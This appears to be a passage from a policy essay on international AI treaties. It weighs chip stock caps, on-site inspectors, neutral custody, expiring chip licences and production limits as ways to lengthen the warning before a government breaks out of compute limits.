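How other countries could respond depends on how much warning they get. Within three days they could hold an emergency meeting, threaten the government or attack its data centres, but sanctions take months to do damage. Other countries could also start their own training runs. That prospect might deter a government from breaking out, but if it didn't, the result would be the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

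### The case for stock caps

A cap on chips is the most direct way to lengthen the warning time before a breakout. Inspections and licences work only while a government cooperates, but a government that was capped at 16,000 H100s has no more than that on the day it leaves the agreement. Buying or building more takes time and attracts attention.

A cap is also easier to check than a use limit. Inspectors only have to count chips, so they don't need to see a company's code, models or customer data. Governments that would never let foreign inspectors watch what a military data centre was doing might still let them count its chips.

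Without a cap on chip stocks, a treaty gives less protection over time even if every country obeys it, because each new data centre built for permitted work shortens the warning of a breakout. Baker and colleagues recognise this trend and do not expect verification to prevent violations indefinitely. They mention rules on making and acquiring AI hardware as "a costly option" if the world needs more time to prepare its defences.

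### The case against them

Ordinary users would bear much of the burden of a stock cap. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, so most of the world's AI chips were used for something other than those companies' models. OpenAI's share also has to serve about a billion users. With a cap of 16,000 H100-equivalents, the United States would keep about 0.1% of its chips and China less than 1%.

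A looser cap is less painful but achieves much less. With a cap of one million H100-equivalents each, China would give up half its stock and the United States more than nine tenths, and either could still reach 10^26 FLOP in three days.

That example also shows why the two countries would struggle to agree on caps. Equal caps would take almost everything from the United States. A freeze at present levels would require neither side to give anything up at first, but it would fix the American advantage at about seven to one, and if Salib is right, China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Nuclear warheads were easier to cap partly because they had no civilian use.

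Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is 660,000, about 40 times a cap of 16,000. If both countries cut their declared stocks to that cap and China also kept a tenth of the smuggled chips hidden, China would have about five times as many chips as its rival. A hidden stock gives a bigger advantage under a tighter cap, so a country would be reckless to accept a tight one before the register had accounted for nearly all existing chips.

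Opponents of caps can also argue that a developer needs more than chips to train a model. It also needs data, tested code and people who know how to run a very large cluster, and it usually does smaller trials in the weeks before a large training run. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting inspectors inside AI companies, where they could question staff, examine the hardware and use AI to search company records. The inspectors might notice these preparations long before training began.

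This would help most against a company acting alone. A government planning to break out could keep its data and code from before the agreement and present its trials as permitted research. Experienced engineers would still be working on existing models. If AI agents can do most of the engineering, there may be few people to interview. Inspectors could plausibly add some weeks to the warning. That is a large gain when the run itself takes three days, but it falls short of the months that a cap would provide.

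Strict national caps look impractical for now. At the thresholds in most treaty proposals, any cap that gave months of warning would take away nearly all the chips now in use, and nobody could yet verify it. A cap would be more realistic if the parties were confident that the dangerous level was 10^28 FLOP or more. At 10^28, a country could have 1.6 million H100s and still leave 180 days' warning.

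### Custody, expiring licences and limits on production

One way to slow a breakout without removing the chips is to put them under someone else's control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. Harack and colleagues would use such a centre to test sensitive code and models for compliance. Harack (2026) adds in *AI Verification* that such tools need not expose the secrets of states or companies.

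Hosting a country's main stock of chips would be a much bigger job. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents at 10 MW, so a million would need 1,000 MW, about the output of a large power station. The host would also need to be strong enough to resist pressure from either side. If it were, a government that wanted to break out would have to seize the chips by force or replace them, and either would take longer than expelling a few inspectors. Supervised data centres on a country's own soil, as in MIRI's draft, are easier to arrange, but they give other countries notice of a breakout without delaying it.

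Chips that stop working without a renewed licence would delay a breakout, provided that each licence expires before a government could finish the training run. For a million H100s and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, licences would have to last less than three days. One-day licences would allow at most 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP before the chips stopped. With ten million H100s, a government could pass the limit in seven hours, so renewals would have to be almost hourly, and a fault in the licensing system could quickly shut down services that millions of people use.

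The government would also have physical possession of its chips and a strong incentive to break the locks. Baker and colleagues doubt the security of present hardware. They report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and that Intel listed 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology. Flaws in a chip's design usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

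Many governments would object to a rival being able to switch off their chips. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a country's own machines approve the licences and the other side only monitors the requests. This would help inspectors notice chips missing from the register, but it would not stop a breakout.

Limits on new production are the most practical of these measures in the short term, because so few factories make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could halt production as a last resort. If every new chip went straight from the factory to a registered site, inspectors would only have to search for hidden chips once, at the start of the agreement. But a limit would not affect the chips countries have already bought. Even if production had stopped at the end of 2025, China could reach 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks and the United States in two days.

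A production limit would also slow the spread of better chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made in the next two years will provide about 84% of all the computing power sold by then. Requiring secure licences in new chips would therefore bring most of the stock under control fairly quickly, without replacing old chips. The remaining 16% would include every chip that exists today, which are already enough for a fast breakout. Those chips would still need custody or slow connections, starting with the largest clusters, which could complete a forbidden run soonest.
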